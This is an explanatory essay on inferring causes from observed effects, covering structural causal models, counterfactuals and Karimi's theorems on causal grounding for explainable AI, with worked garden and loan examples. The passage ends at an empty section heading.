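# Inferring causes from observed effects, and its role in explainable AI

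## Explaining an event and predicting one

Retrospective causal attribution means judging which earlier events or conditions caused a past outcome. A court does this when it decides whether a drug made a patient ill, and an engineer does it when she looks for the fault that caused a crash. Prediction means inferring what will follow from present conditions. Both use knowledge of how causes work, but someone who predicts well can still be unable to explain why a particular event happened, and much of the theory concerns why this is so. Causal attribution is relevant to explainable AI (XAI), the methods for making an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people, because a person who asks why a system gave some output is often asking what caused it.

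### Effects of causes and causes of effects

In 2014 more than three thousand women in the United States sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) opens with this case because it depended on two separate questions. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not established the general claim for daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg, but it was willing to consider it for 80 mg. It examined two women's cases closely and held that neither could establish the individual claim.

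Dawid distinguishes questions about "effects of causes", which concern what an action would lead to, from questions about "causes of effects", which concern whether an observed outcome was due to an observed exposure. John Stuart Mill drew the same distinction, using the same phrases, in 1843. He warned that the effects of causes are far easier to study, but according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013), later writers largely ignored the warning.

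Their example shows the difficulty. Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a good clinical trial, 30% of the people who took aspirin lost their headache within half an hour, compared with 12% of those who took none. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, these two figures are enough for her to decide to take the aspirin. Now suppose she took it, the headache went away, and she wants to know whether the aspirin was the cause. She already knows that both events happened, so there is no uncertain event left for the trial's percentages to apply to. She needs to know what would have happened without the aspirin. Some people recover anyway, and the trial cannot show whether Ann was one of them, because nobody can both take and not take an aspirin on the same occasion.

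Philosophers draw a related distinction between type causation, which concerns kinds of events, and token causation (also called actual causation), which concerns particular events. *From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026) illustrates the two with "Smoking causes cancer" and "Alice's smoking caused her cancer", respectively. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that every existing framework defines type causation precisely, but that a universal mathematical definition of actual causation has been hard to find.

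Many writers treat type causation as forward-looking and actual causation as backward-looking, as *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) does. Commenges (2019), in *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach*, objects that this confuses direction (forward or backward) with level (individual or population), and he seems right. Most disputes over attribution do concern single past events, but direction and level can vary independently. A doctor who chooses a treatment for one patient asks a forward question about an individual, while the epidemiologists who wondered in the 1950s why lung cancer had become more common asked a backward question about a population.

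What counts as a cause can also depend on whether we look forward or back. In *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023) describe a driver who heads north on a highway with three exits into a small town. She takes exit B, drives straight east through the town and gets stuck on access road B, the only jammed road leading out. If we look forward over all possible routes, exit B is not a necessary cause of hitting the jam, because some routes reach it from other exits. If we look back at her drive, we compare it with the most similar drives that avoid exit B. Those differ from hers in a single direction of travel and end on clear roads, so taking exit B was a cause of her delay.

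### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

To make such comparisons exact, researchers commonly use a structural causal model: a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its direct causes and on background factors outside the model. The standard account comes from the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, whose first example is a forest fire. The model has three variables, for lightning, for an arsonist's lit match and for the fire itself. Dry wood and enough oxygen belong to the background. Given those, the equation for fire is

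fire = lightning OR match.

As in a programming language, the equals sign here assigns the left side a value based on the values on the right, and not the other way around.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x, overriding whatever normally determines it. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Preventing the lightning reduces the model to fire = match. Putting out the fire does not affect the lightning, because fire does not appear in the equation for lightning.

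A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. To evaluate one, an analyst keeps the background factors as they were, intervenes on the variable in question and works out what would have followed. The most familiar use is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes the rule in civil court, where a defendant is to blame if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. The test fails when two events were each enough to produce the outcome, and definitions of actual cause exist largely to fix this problem.

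Even where the test works, someone has to choose the alternative to compare with what happened. Dawid and Musio describe a patient, Juanita, who took 80 mg of Lipitor daily for three years and developed diabetes. The alternative could be taking no Lipitor, taking 40 mg, or stopping after two years, and each comparison may give a different answer. The choice can be a matter of policy that no amount of data would settle. When American states sued tobacco companies for the health-care costs of smoking, the companies could have argued that smokers die early and so save the health services money. Dawid and colleagues report that courts have usually ruled that defence inadmissible and have compared the actual world with an imagined one in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health.

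Halpern and Pearl define causes with a model that already contains causal equations. They answer the worry that this is circular by saying that they do not aim to reduce causation to something else. They use generic knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, to determine what caused one particular fire. Every verdict therefore depends on the model, and two people with different models can reach different verdicts on the same facts. Halpern and Pearl count this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better.

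Delbianco and colleagues object for a different reason, that researchers mostly use these models to compute averages over populations and so overlook the individual. They concede that the models can express an individual effect once the background values are fixed for that person, but fixing those values is difficult in practice. In Juanita's case, the background would have to include everything that, together with her taking Lipitor, determines whether she becomes diabetic, and Dawid and Musio doubt that anyone could list it all.

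Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, according to the information they require:

- Association. What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? Records of past patients are enough, because the question is only how seeing one thing should change belief in another.
- Intervention. What will happen to sales if a shop doubles its price? Past sales figures cannot answer this alone, since customers will react to the new price, and earlier price rises may have come in different market conditions. An experiment can answer it, as can a suitable causal model combined with data.
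- Counterfactual. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? Here even a perfect experiment falls short, because nobody can go back to the people who took the drug and watch them not take it.

Information from one level can be used to answer questions at that level and below, but not at higher levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning, which learns to predict labels from examples, at the level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, algorithms that try actions and learn from the rewards, at the level of intervention. Retrospective attribution belongs to the counterfactual level.

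### Diagnosis, attribution and explanation

"Inferring causes from effects" covers three tasks. Diagnosis means working out which possible cause was present. Attribution means deciding whether one known event caused another. Explanation also involves a listener, so the explainer has to choose which causes to mention.

A garden is enough to show the difference. On any given night the sprinkler is on with probability 0.3, and it rains, independently, with probability 0.2. The grass is wet in the morning if either happens:

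wet = sprinkler OR rain.

Prediction is trivial. If the sprinkler is on, the grass will be wet, so P(wet | sprinkler) = 1.

For diagnosis, imagine a neighbour who sees wet grass over the fence and wonders whether the sprinkler ran. The grass stays dry only if there was neither sprinkler nor rain, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so it is wet with probability 0.44. Bayes' theorem then gives

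P(sprinkler | wet) = (1 × 0.3) / 0.44 = 0.68.

Dawid and Musio call this task backcasting and consider it, like forecasting, purely statistical. The neighbour could do it without the theorem or a causal model, by keeping a diary of wet mornings and counting how often the sprinkler had run. Writers since Laplace have described such calculations as finding the probabilities of causes. Dawid and Musio think the word "cause" is inappropriate here, because proof that Juanita took Lipitor would not prove that Lipitor gave her diabetes.

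Attribution begins once the neighbour knows that the grass is wet and that the sprinkler ran. Whether the grass would have been dry without the sprinkler depends on the rain. The wet grass is no evidence of rain here, since the sprinkler would have wetted it regardless, so the probability of rain is still 0.2. If the sprinkler is switched off in the model and the weather is left as it was, the grass is dry with probability 0.8. This figure is the sprinkler's probability of causation. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018) mentions that Pearl calls it the probability of necessity.

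The 0.8 reflects uncertainty about the rain, not the sprinkler's share of the cause. Checking a rain gauge would change it to 1 or 0. A neighbour who knows only that the grass is wet should put the probability that the sprinkler ran and made the difference at 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.55. Treating the diagnosis of 0.68 as an attribution overstates this probability.

The garden example also shows why observing an effect differs from producing it. The probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.3, and seeing wet grass raises it to 0.68. If the neighbour wets the lawn herself by emptying a bucket over it, the probability stays at 0.3, because the wet grass then carries no information about the sprinkler.

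Researchers disagree about whether attribution needs counterfactuals. Dawid and Musio hold that only backward questions need them. Commenges thinks that neither kind needs counterfactual variables, and he judges whether a treatment caused an outcome by comparing the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment. In the garden example, the probability is 1 with the sprinkler and 0.2 without it, which correctly points to the sprinkler as the cause. If we also know that it rained, both probabilities are 1, which agrees with the but-for test. But the method works here because the garden has only one background factor, which a gauge can record. Ann's probability of recovery is 30% with aspirin and 12% without it. That is a good reason to think that aspirin helps people like her, but it leaves open whether she would have recovered anyway. On that narrower question, Dawid and Musio have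 the stronger argument, though they admit that counterfactuals introduce some arbitrariness.

Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why ask Why?*, take a middle position. They treat "why did this happen?" as a useful prompt for checking a model and forming new hypotheses, and they expect the answers to be statements about the effects of causes. This approach is more useful to a scientist choosing what to study next than to a judge deciding about one plaintiff.

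Explanation depends on what the listener already knows. For Halpern and Pearl, an explanation adds information to someone's knowledge, so a gardener who switched the sprinkler on herself learns nothing from hearing that it ran. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) ties the choice of explanation to the decision the listener faces. In one example, Bob hears about a house fire and wants to protect his own house. He needs to know which factors can start fires in houses like his, so a cause peculiar to the burnt house would be of little use to him. A listener who wants to assign responsibility for the fire needs to know its causes, including any peculiar to that house. People also have habits in picking causes that no causal model includes.

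### Causes of an output and causes in the world

Software engineers needed explanations before the present wave of AI. Model checking tests a mathematical model of a program against a formal specification. It can show that the program violates the specification and produce a run in which it does. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that the engineer then knows that something is wrong but not why, and they survey methods for finding the causes. Backward-looking methods help with debugging after a failure, and forward-looking ones help while a system is still being designed. They also mention work that explains the predictions of machine-learning models with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

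XAI methods of this kind search for causes of a model's output, but the user may want the cause of the event that the output is about. Suppose a program examines photographs of the lawn and reports whether the sprinkler ran. Wet grass in the photograph causes the program to report "sprinkler on", and editing the photograph to show dry grass changes the report. In the garden, the sprinkler caused the wet grass. A user who mistook the explanation of the report for an explanation of what happened in the garden would therefore reverse cause and effect.

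Real mistakes would be harder to spot. Imagine a program that estimates diabetes risk from medical records and gives a higher score to patients with a Lipitor prescription. It might have learned this pattern because the drug causes diabetes, or because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at higher risk. In either case, Juanita's score might have been lower without the prescription in her record. The prescription would then help explain her score, but that would not show whether Lipitor made her ill.

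The attribution of the score is also much easier to check. An engineer can delete the prescription from the record, rerun the program with everything else unchanged and read the new score. There is no equivalent test for Juanita, because no one can observe how her three years would have gone without the drug.

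## The argument that explainable AI depends on causal reasoning

Advocates of causal reasoning in XAI differ in how much they claim for it. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, call it an important component of the field. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, offers a proof that nobody can answer all of XAI's central questions correctly without the true causal model.

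### A review of 51 papers

Carloni and colleagues reviewed papers on causality and XAI to find out how the two fields relate. In July and September 2022, they searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Web of Science and the ACM Guide to Computing Literature for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "causal", a word beginning with "expla", a name for XAI and a term such as "machine learning". The search returned 222 records, and 107 remained after they removed duplicates, one thesis and two book chapters. They then excluded two papers as irrelevant, two whose full text they could not get, 11 that were too short or too low in quality, and 41 that were out of scope. They sorted the remaining 51 by trial and error into three views of how the fields relate.

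On one view, XAI fails because it ignores causality. Machine-learning models learn correlations, so it is right to warn against drawing causal conclusions about the world from their predictions, or from explanations of those predictions. But Carloni and colleagues go too far when they add that "causal explanations cannot be provided for AI yet". Rerunning the diabetes-risk program without the Lipitor prescription can already identify a cause of a patient's score.

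The same ambiguity affects a finding they report from Watson and colleagues (2022), who showed that explanations of image classifiers can change when someone retrains the model in ways unrelated to the task. This is a serious defect if an explanation should describe the world. But if it should describe the model, both explanations may be right, because two separately trained models may work differently.

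Only three papers openly took the view that XAI can help scientists find causal hypotheses. One of them, by Zednik and Boelsen (2022), compares two uses of counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to an input that would have changed the output. In the first, a bank's program rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that doubling the applicant's income would have led to approval. Because the program makes the decision, any change that would alter its output would also alter the outcome. In the second, a program estimates a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes, and the explanation is that a lower weight would have reduced the estimate. Losing weight might not reduce the patient's real risk, however, because the program only approximates the biology. Zednik and Boelsen conclude that such explanations can suggest which experiments are worth doing but cannot replace them.

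Even in the bank's case, an applicant can rarely change one input alone. Karimi gives the example of someone advised to get more education. By the time she has the degree, she is older and may earn a different salary, and the bank's program will use both.

Carloni and colleagues prefer the view that causality is a basis for XAI, and they group three kinds of work under it. Some researchers use causal tools, such as interventions, to improve existing XAI methods. Others use structural causal models to compute counterfactuals, and a third group treats access to a system's causal model as an explanation in itself. The reviewers admit that causal models rest on strong assumptions that are often untestable, and that a causal diagram with hundreds of variables would be too complicated to read. They reply that people also reason from unproven assumptions and that a decision tree with hundreds of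 nodes is no easier to follow. Both replies are fair, but the problem of size counts against the view, held in some of the reviewed papers, that a model built on a causal structure is automatically interpretable.

Carloni and colleagues' review could not include XAI papers that never mentioned causes. The 51 papers in their review therefore show how researchers connect XAI with causality, but not how much of XAI needs that connection. Carloni and colleagues also left out preprints and did not follow up the references in the papers they found, and they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work as a result.

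The closest earlier review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), mapped the keywords of the literature and found AI and causality closely connected, but very little work that connected causal relations to XAI. Chou and colleagues saw this gap as an opening for new research. XAI had grown without much causal theory, which a sceptic could raise as an objection, but growth is poor evidence that the explanations were any good.

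*Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025), a thesis that includes the review, adds an August 2024 check of newer papers, which Carloni placed under the same three views. He chose papers he thought influential, so their good fit only weakly supports the scheme. However, two of them sharpen the argument.

Pichler and Hartig (2023) explain why the best predictor need not be the true causal model. People who want accurate predictions will often drop a feature that overlaps with others, because it adds uncertainty and little information. But if they want to estimate an effect, they may have to keep it to control for confounding, the distortion that arises when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. An explanation that describes the predictor perfectly can therefore be a poor guide to action.

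Baron (2023) proposes two tests for XAI methods. A method passes the basic test if it always gives genuine causal information, and the complete test if it always gives every causal factor behind the model's output. According to Carloni, Baron finds that ordinary counterfactual explanations pass the basic test but fail the complete one. A user therefore learns at least one cause of the output but cannot tell whether the method has left others out. Karimi cites Baron as a critic of counterfactual methods that lack causal grounding, which is accurate but leaves out that these methods pass the basic test.

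### The claim about retrospective attribution

In their review's discussion of causal models as explanations, Carloni and colleagues link XAI to retrospective attribution. They write that much of causality theory concerns inferring causes from effects, and that "causality lies at the heart of explanation-based social constructs such as explainability". They conclude that causal reasoning is an important component of XAI and cite Wu and colleagues (2021), a conference survey of causal reasoning in medicine.

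The wording may be older. In 2020 Ibrahim and colleagues had presented the Actual Causality Canvas, an open-source tool in which users build a causal model, enter the facts of a case and ask what caused what. The subtitle of their paper is "a general framework for explanation-based socio-technical constructs", which is very close to the phrase for which the reviewers cite Wu. This makes Ibrahim's paper a likely origin of the phrase, though a subtitle cannot settle who first made the argument. Whoever did, it is an argument and not an experimental result, and it runs roughly as follows:

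- Much of causality theory is about finding the causes of events that have already happened.
- To explain an event is to give its causes.
- XAI sets out to explain the outputs of AI systems, which are events that have already happened.
- Therefore XAI needs causal reasoning.

The statement about causality theory fits the literature on actual causes, including Halpern and Pearl's definitions, but it fits statistics much less well. *Causality from Bottom to Top* (Weinberg, Premebida and Faria, 2024) compares common approaches to causal inference, several of which are designed to estimate what a treatment does. In Dawid's terms, these methods study the effects of causes. Difference-in-differences, for example, estimates a treatment's average effect by comparing how outcomes change over time in a treated group and an untreated one.

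Karimi makes a similar point about the potential outcomes framework, a standard approach in statistics that compares what would happen to each person with and without a treatment. He considers it well suited to asking how much extra sleep improves people's mood on average, but less suited to asking what a particular person's mood would have been today had they slept longer.

The conclusion does not depend on the statement about causality theory. If explaining means giving causes, and XAI must explain outputs, then XAI needs causal reasoning even if every existing theory covers only reasoning from causes to effects. The state of the theory affects whether XAI researchers can use existing tools or have to build new ones.

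Philosophers have disputed for decades whether explaining something means giving its causes. Carloni and colleagues recount that Hempel and Oppenheim, in 1948, took an explanation to be a deduction from general laws and the conditions at the time. For example, one can explain the volume of a gas by applying the ideal gas law to measurements such as its pressure. On their account, only some such explanations are causal. Salmon objected in 1984 that a good scientific explanation has to identify causal influences.

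A similar disagreement exists within XAI. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) lists nine types of explanation that a health-care provider might want from an AI system, each with a sample question. A provider who asks in what other situations the system has applied a recommendation wants a case-based explanation. One who asks what percentage of similar patients recovered after the treatment wants a statistical explanation. Neither explanation identifies a cause of the recommendation or of the patient's condition, but both could help the provider decide whether to follow the recommendation. The review by Carloni and colleagues also covers work defending non-causal explanations, including a small user study in which people liked causal explanations best as charts and least as text.

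A defender of the argument could say that past cases and recovery rates justify a recommendation without explaining it. That seems right for anyone who asks why the system produced this output, but the reply concedes that people want more from XAI than an answer to that question. Chari and colleagues list causal methods among the promising directions for research because they expect causal justifications to build trust. Their catalogue also includes trace-based explanations, which report the steps a system took to reach its result. These traces are causal in the sense that matters to an engineer, since changing a step can change the result.

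The remaining claim, about outputs, is where the argument is easiest to misapply. Several of the papers that Carloni and colleagues collect under "accessing the causal model is explaining" explain events in the world rather than the outputs of an AI system. Yang and colleagues (2022) use a causal network to trace manufacturing faults to their source, so that engineers know what to repair. Sahoh and Choksuriwong (2022) combine expert knowledge with posts from Twitter to recognise emergencies and suggest their causes. These systems may well be useful, and they support the view that causal models help with explanation in general, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone needs a causal model to explain a neural network's output.

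Hoque and Mueller's *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) combines causal inference with explainable AI. Its users choose a dataset, run an algorithm that proposes a causal diagram, correct the diagram if they wish, and then change input values to see the effect on the predicted outcome. Hoque and Mueller quote Pearl's statement that causal models aim to explain why things happened, and comment that this "aligns perfectly with the objective of XAI". The two aims nearly align in their tool because its predictions come from the causal diagram itself, so a user who follows the arrows learns how the tool reached its prediction. She also learns how the world works only if the arrows are right, since a wrong diagram can lead to a mistaken prediction even though the explanation accurately shows how the tool reached it.

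### Karimi's six questions

Karimi begins by listing more than a dozen surveys of XAI, each with over a thousand citations. He notes that researchers still disagree about definitions, measures of quality, and whether to explain complex models or replace them with simple ones. Many blame the lack of a ground truth against which to check an explanation. Karimi thinks the causal model that governs the system is that ground truth, and that researchers have hardly tried to find it.

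He sorts the questions people ask of XAI into three pairs and matches each pair to a level of Pearl's hierarchy.

| Subject | Questions | What a correct answer must match in the true causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains how the data are distributed? Which underlying factors produce them? | The distribution of the observed variables, and the factors that generate them |
| AI model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal parts work? | The results of interventions |
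| Single decision | Why this output for this input? Why would another input have led to a different one? | The counterfactual outcomes for this case |

People may ask about the data, and so about the world (why are most successful applicants male?), or about a decision (how can I get my rejected loan approved?).

Karimi then proves two theorems. Here M is the true structural causal model, and Q(M) is the answer that M implies for a question Q. Under his Definition 4.1, an answer is "accurate and complete" only if it is exactly Q(M).

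The sufficiency theorem (Theorem 4.2) is that anyone with full access to M can answer all six questions accurately and completely. Karimi assumes that the model has no causal loops, that no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once, and that the background factors are well defined. The proof takes the questions in turn. The equations and the probabilities of the background factors determine the distribution of the data. Replacing an equation gives the result of an intervention. For a single decision, one infers the background factors from what happened, changes the input and computes the new output.

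Karimi's necessity theorem (Theorem 4.4) is that a model M′ with at least one wrong equation, or wrong probabilities for the background factors, gives an inaccurate or incomplete answer to at least one of the six questions. To prove this, Karimi needs to assume that any two different models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions (Assumption 4.3).

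### How much the theorems prove

Both results follow almost directly from the definitions and assumptions. A correct answer is defined as whatever follows from M, so having M is enough to give correct answers. The necessity theorem assumes that Q(M′) differs from Q(M) for some question. Since Q(M) is by definition the only correct answer, M′ gives a wrong answer to that question.

The garden example can help us judge whether the assumption is believable. Suppose that nobody records the rain. In the true model, the sprinkler wets the grass. In a rival model with the arrow reversed, the grass is wet with probability 0.44, and wet grass switches the sprinkler on with probability 0.68. Both models imply that the sprinkler runs and the grass is wet on 30% of days, that the grass alone is wet on 14%, and that neither happens on 56%, so a diary could never show which model is true. The neighbour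 could distinguish them by wetting the lawn herself with a bucket of water, because the probability that the sprinkler ran would then stay at 0.3 in the true model but become 0.68 in the reversed one.

This supports Karimi's view that interventions can separate models that data cannot. It also shows that the need for the true causal model is limited. The reversed model is badly wrong, yet it describes the data perfectly, so a neighbour who only wants to guess from wet grass whether the sprinkler ran could use it safely. Karimi notes in his appendix that two models with the same distribution will agree on both of his questions about data, although this fits poorly with his definition, which also requires a correct answer to match the factors that generate the data. This agreement means that some of the six questions can be answered without the true causal model. The theorem guarantees only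 that a wrong model will fail on at least one of the six, so a user with one question may never encounter the failure.

Some differences between models should not matter. Suppose that a hidden fair coin inside the timer decides whether the sprinkler runs. In one model it runs on heads and in another on tails. The equations differ, but the two models give the same results for every observation, intervention and counterfactual that concerns only the sprinkler and the grass. To satisfy Assumption 4.3, one of the six questions would have to be about which side the coin landed on. Karimi could exclude such pairs, because he applies the assumption only to a chosen class of models, but the argument would then depend on the choice of class.

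A larger difficulty is that M has to stand for two things. In the theorems, Karimi describes it as the model of the process that generated the data. Elsewhere he distinguishes the world's causal model, which is used to answer questions about the data, from the AI model's own causal model, which is used to answer questions about how the AI works. The proof does not keep the two separate. Karimi argues that without causal information nobody can say how an AI model turns inputs into outputs, because a hidden factor might influence both input and output, or the output might cause the input. Either possibility could mislead someone studying Lipitor and diabetes, but not an engineer who can run the program, because she sets the whole input herself and observes the output. An outsider who has only incomplete logs of past cases could still be misled.

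The engineer's position also exposes a weakness in the sufficiency theorem. Anyone who has the code and weights of a neural network already has its true causal model in full detail. By the theorem, they can answer every question about how the network works and why it gave a particular output. Yet people developed XAI because they had the weights and still did not understand the network. Karimi partly accepts this. He counts mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations, as a successful case of exact causal discovery, but says that no person can follow billions of low-level parts. He writes that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would not help until someone translated it into concepts that people use. An answer that is "accurate and complete" in his sense may therefore still not be an explanation, and the theorems do not cover the translation.

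### An ideal to approximate

Karimi anticipates the objection that his result is a tautology, and answers that the theorems define an ideal. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest achievable error rate on a given kind of data. Hardly anyone has that classifier, but it defines the ideal that machine learning researchers try to approach. He argues that the true causal model does the same for XAI researchers and gives the field a principled way to measure progress.

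The comparison is helpful up to a point. Researchers can rank two classifiers without knowing the optimal one, because they can count each classifier's errors on labelled examples. They can similarly test explanations of a program's output by changing the input as the explanation suggests and rerunning the program. Experiments can also test some causal claims about the world. But no such test is possible in Juanita's case. Although the ideal defines what a correct explanation of her diabetes would be, nobody can measure how close two rival explanations come to it.

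Karimi acknowledges practical obstacles to causal discovery. Hidden common causes can lead an algorithm to infer a false causal link. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal diagrams often fit even unlimited data. He admits that he seems to be replacing the hard problem of explanation with the equally hard problem of causal discovery, but he thinks it is better to work on that problem openly than to keep inventing XAI methods that nobody can properly evaluate.

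In practice he recommends approximate causal models that include whatever experts already know, mainly because causal mechanisms tend to be stable. When conditions change, usually one mechanism changes and the rest stay the same. In the garden, a wet season might raise the chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability that the sprinkler ran, given wet grass, would then fall from 0.68 to 0.46, so a neighbour relying on her old diary would be misled. But the equation wet = sprinkler OR rain would still hold.

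This is a good reason to want causal knowledge, but it does not follow from the theorems. The necessity theorem implies that every approximate model fails at least one question, and it does not distinguish a slightly wrong model from a useless one. Karimi lists as an open problem how errors in a discovered causal model affect the explanations people draw from it.

He also narrows his thesis by conceding that correlational explanations may be enough when the goal is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal grounding someone needs depends on what they want to do. Suppose that the diabetes program gives unusually high scores to patients from one hospital. Comparing averages is enough to reveal this and to justify an investigation. The engineer deciding what to fix has to know whether the program is reacting to something in the hospital's records. A doctor deciding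 how to treat the patients has to know whether they really are at higher risk, and only she needs a causal model of the disease.

Karimi's examples of correlational explanations are feature importances, which rate how much each input matters, and saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image. "Correlational" describes their relation to the world better than their relation to the program, because a rating obtained by altering an input and rerunning the program measures an effect on its output.

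The last objection he considers is that structural causal models may be a poor match for the way people reason. Drawing on psychological research, he says that people think about physical events in terms of objects, forces and properties such as mass and friction. They readily ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. Such questions are hard to express in a model whose variables are fixed in advance. Halpern and Pearl's model of the forest fire, for example, has no variable for the forest, so it cannot represent what would have happened without the trees.

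Someone could add a variable for the trees, but only after thinking of the question. Karimi suggests extending structural models with higher-level concepts that match how people organise their knowledge, and he says that this research is unfinished. He allows that critics may be right that explanations for people will need different tools, such as simulations based on physics. That would count against structural models more than against causal explanation, since a person who imagines taking an object away is still asking what difference it made. In his appendix, Karimi retreats to roughly this position. There he mainly claims that the questions of XAI are causal, and he describes structural models as one principled framework for answering them, although his necessity theorem requires a structural model.

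## Computing what would have happened otherwise

An analyst with a structural causal model can work out what would have happened in a particular case if a variable had been different. Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the case's background factors from the observed facts. Action means setting the variable to its alternative value. Prediction means recomputing everything that depends on that variable, with the background factors unchanged. Many XAI methods produce outputs labelled counterfactuals without following these steps, so their results can differ from those the steps would give.

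### Three answers for one applicant

Suppose that a lender scores applicants on their income I and savings S, both in thousands of dollars:

S = 0.5 × I + U

score = I + 2S

The background factor U covers everything apart from income that affects a person's savings, such as thrift or medical bills. It averages zero at every level of income. One applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 15, so she scores 70 and the lender refuses her. Would she have got the loan if her income had been 55?

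1. Abduction. People with her income have savings of 20 on average. She has 15, so her U is −5.
2. Action. Set her income to 55 and leave the equation for savings alone.
3. Prediction. Her savings become 27.5 − 5 = 22.5, and her score becomes 55 + 45 = 100.

There are two quicker ways to estimate her score. The first changes the income entry to 55, leaves the savings entry at 15 and reruns the lender's program, which gives 55 + 30 = 85. This leaves out the extra money she would have saved on a higher income. The second takes the average score of people who earn 55. Their savings average 27.5, so their scores average 55 + 55 = 110. This doesn't account for her saving less than most people.

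| Method | Savings | Score | Pass mark 95 | Pass mark 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the income entry | 15 | 85 | Fail | Fail |
| Abduction, action, prediction | 22.5 | 100 | Pass | Fail |
| Average for people who earn 55 | 27.5 | 110 | Pass | Pass |

With a pass mark of 95, the three steps show that she would have got the loan on an income of 55, whereas changing only the entry wrongly predicts a refusal. With a pass mark of 105, she would still have failed on that income, but the average wrongly predicts a pass.

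The other two numbers are correct answers to different questions. If her income was 55 and a clerk typed 40 by mistake, her savings of 15 already reflect her true income, so correcting the entry gives 85. If the lender knows only that a stranger earns 55, the best guess for him is 110.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a general rule for models like this one, in which each background factor is added on. If nobody intervenes on a variable, its new value is its observed value plus any change brought about by its causes. For the applicant's savings, that is 15 + (27.5 − 20) = 22.5. The rule assumes that no hidden factor influences more than one variable.

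The observed facts do not always determine the background. When they do not, abduction gives a probability for each possible background, and the prediction is also a probability. In the garden, wet grass and a running sprinkler left a 0.2 probability of rain, which is where the sprinkler's 0.8 came from.

The answer also depends on the form of the equation. Suppose thrift multiplies savings instead of adding to them, so that S = 0.5 × I × V. The applicant's V is then 0.75, and an income of 55 would have given her savings of about 20.6 and a score of about 96. Both equations fit her file exactly, but with a pass mark of 98 they would lead to different answers about whether a higher income would have helped. Data on other applicants cannot always show which equation is right for her.

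### Searching for the nearest alternative

The counterfactual explanations common in XAI come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper proposes them as a way to give people affected by automated decisions useful explanations without requiring them to understand the program. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earns £30,000 and would have offered him one if he earned £45,000. This is meant to help him understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. By the paper's definition, any variable the explanation does not mention stays constant.

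Finding an explanation of this kind is an optimisation problem. Let f be the program, x the person's actual inputs and y′ the output he wanted. The search looks for alternative inputs x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the program's output is far from the desired one, and the second measures how far the alternative inputs are from the real ones. Raising the weight λ pushes the output closer to the desired one. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This distance favours changing only a few inputs, which keeps explanations short.

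With a pass mark of 95, the applicant who scored 70 could pass with an income of 65 and her present savings, or with savings of 27.5 and her present income. If the median absolute deviation is 10 for incomes and 8 for savings, the distances are 2.5 for the change in income and about 1.6 for the change in savings. The lender would tell her that her savings were too low, because that change has the smaller distance. If savings varied much less between applicants, the lender would mention her income instead, even though its program would be the same.

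The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4, because grades span a much smaller range than exam scores and changing them therefore added little to the distance. With the recommended distance, the grades stayed the same and the exam scores changed. For both of the Black students shown, the search also changed their race to white. Students can't act on that change, but it reveals that the network's predictions depended on race.

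Counterfactual explanations usually compute the first number in the table, 85, because nothing in the objective links the inputs. The search can pair any income with any savings. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the variables as independent. They argue that people can use an explanation to check their personal data for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry, such as the mistyped income, need not affect the others. They also consider accurate causal models too difficult to build and to explain to the public, though they accept that such models might help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

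The first argument is sound for checking data, but it does not cover an applicant who wants to know how her income affected the refusal. If the lender tells her that she needed an income of 65, the lender overstates the requirement, because her savings would have risen with her income and 52.5 would have been enough. She might also wrongly conclude that earning 55 would have made no difference.

### Do the explanations identify causes?

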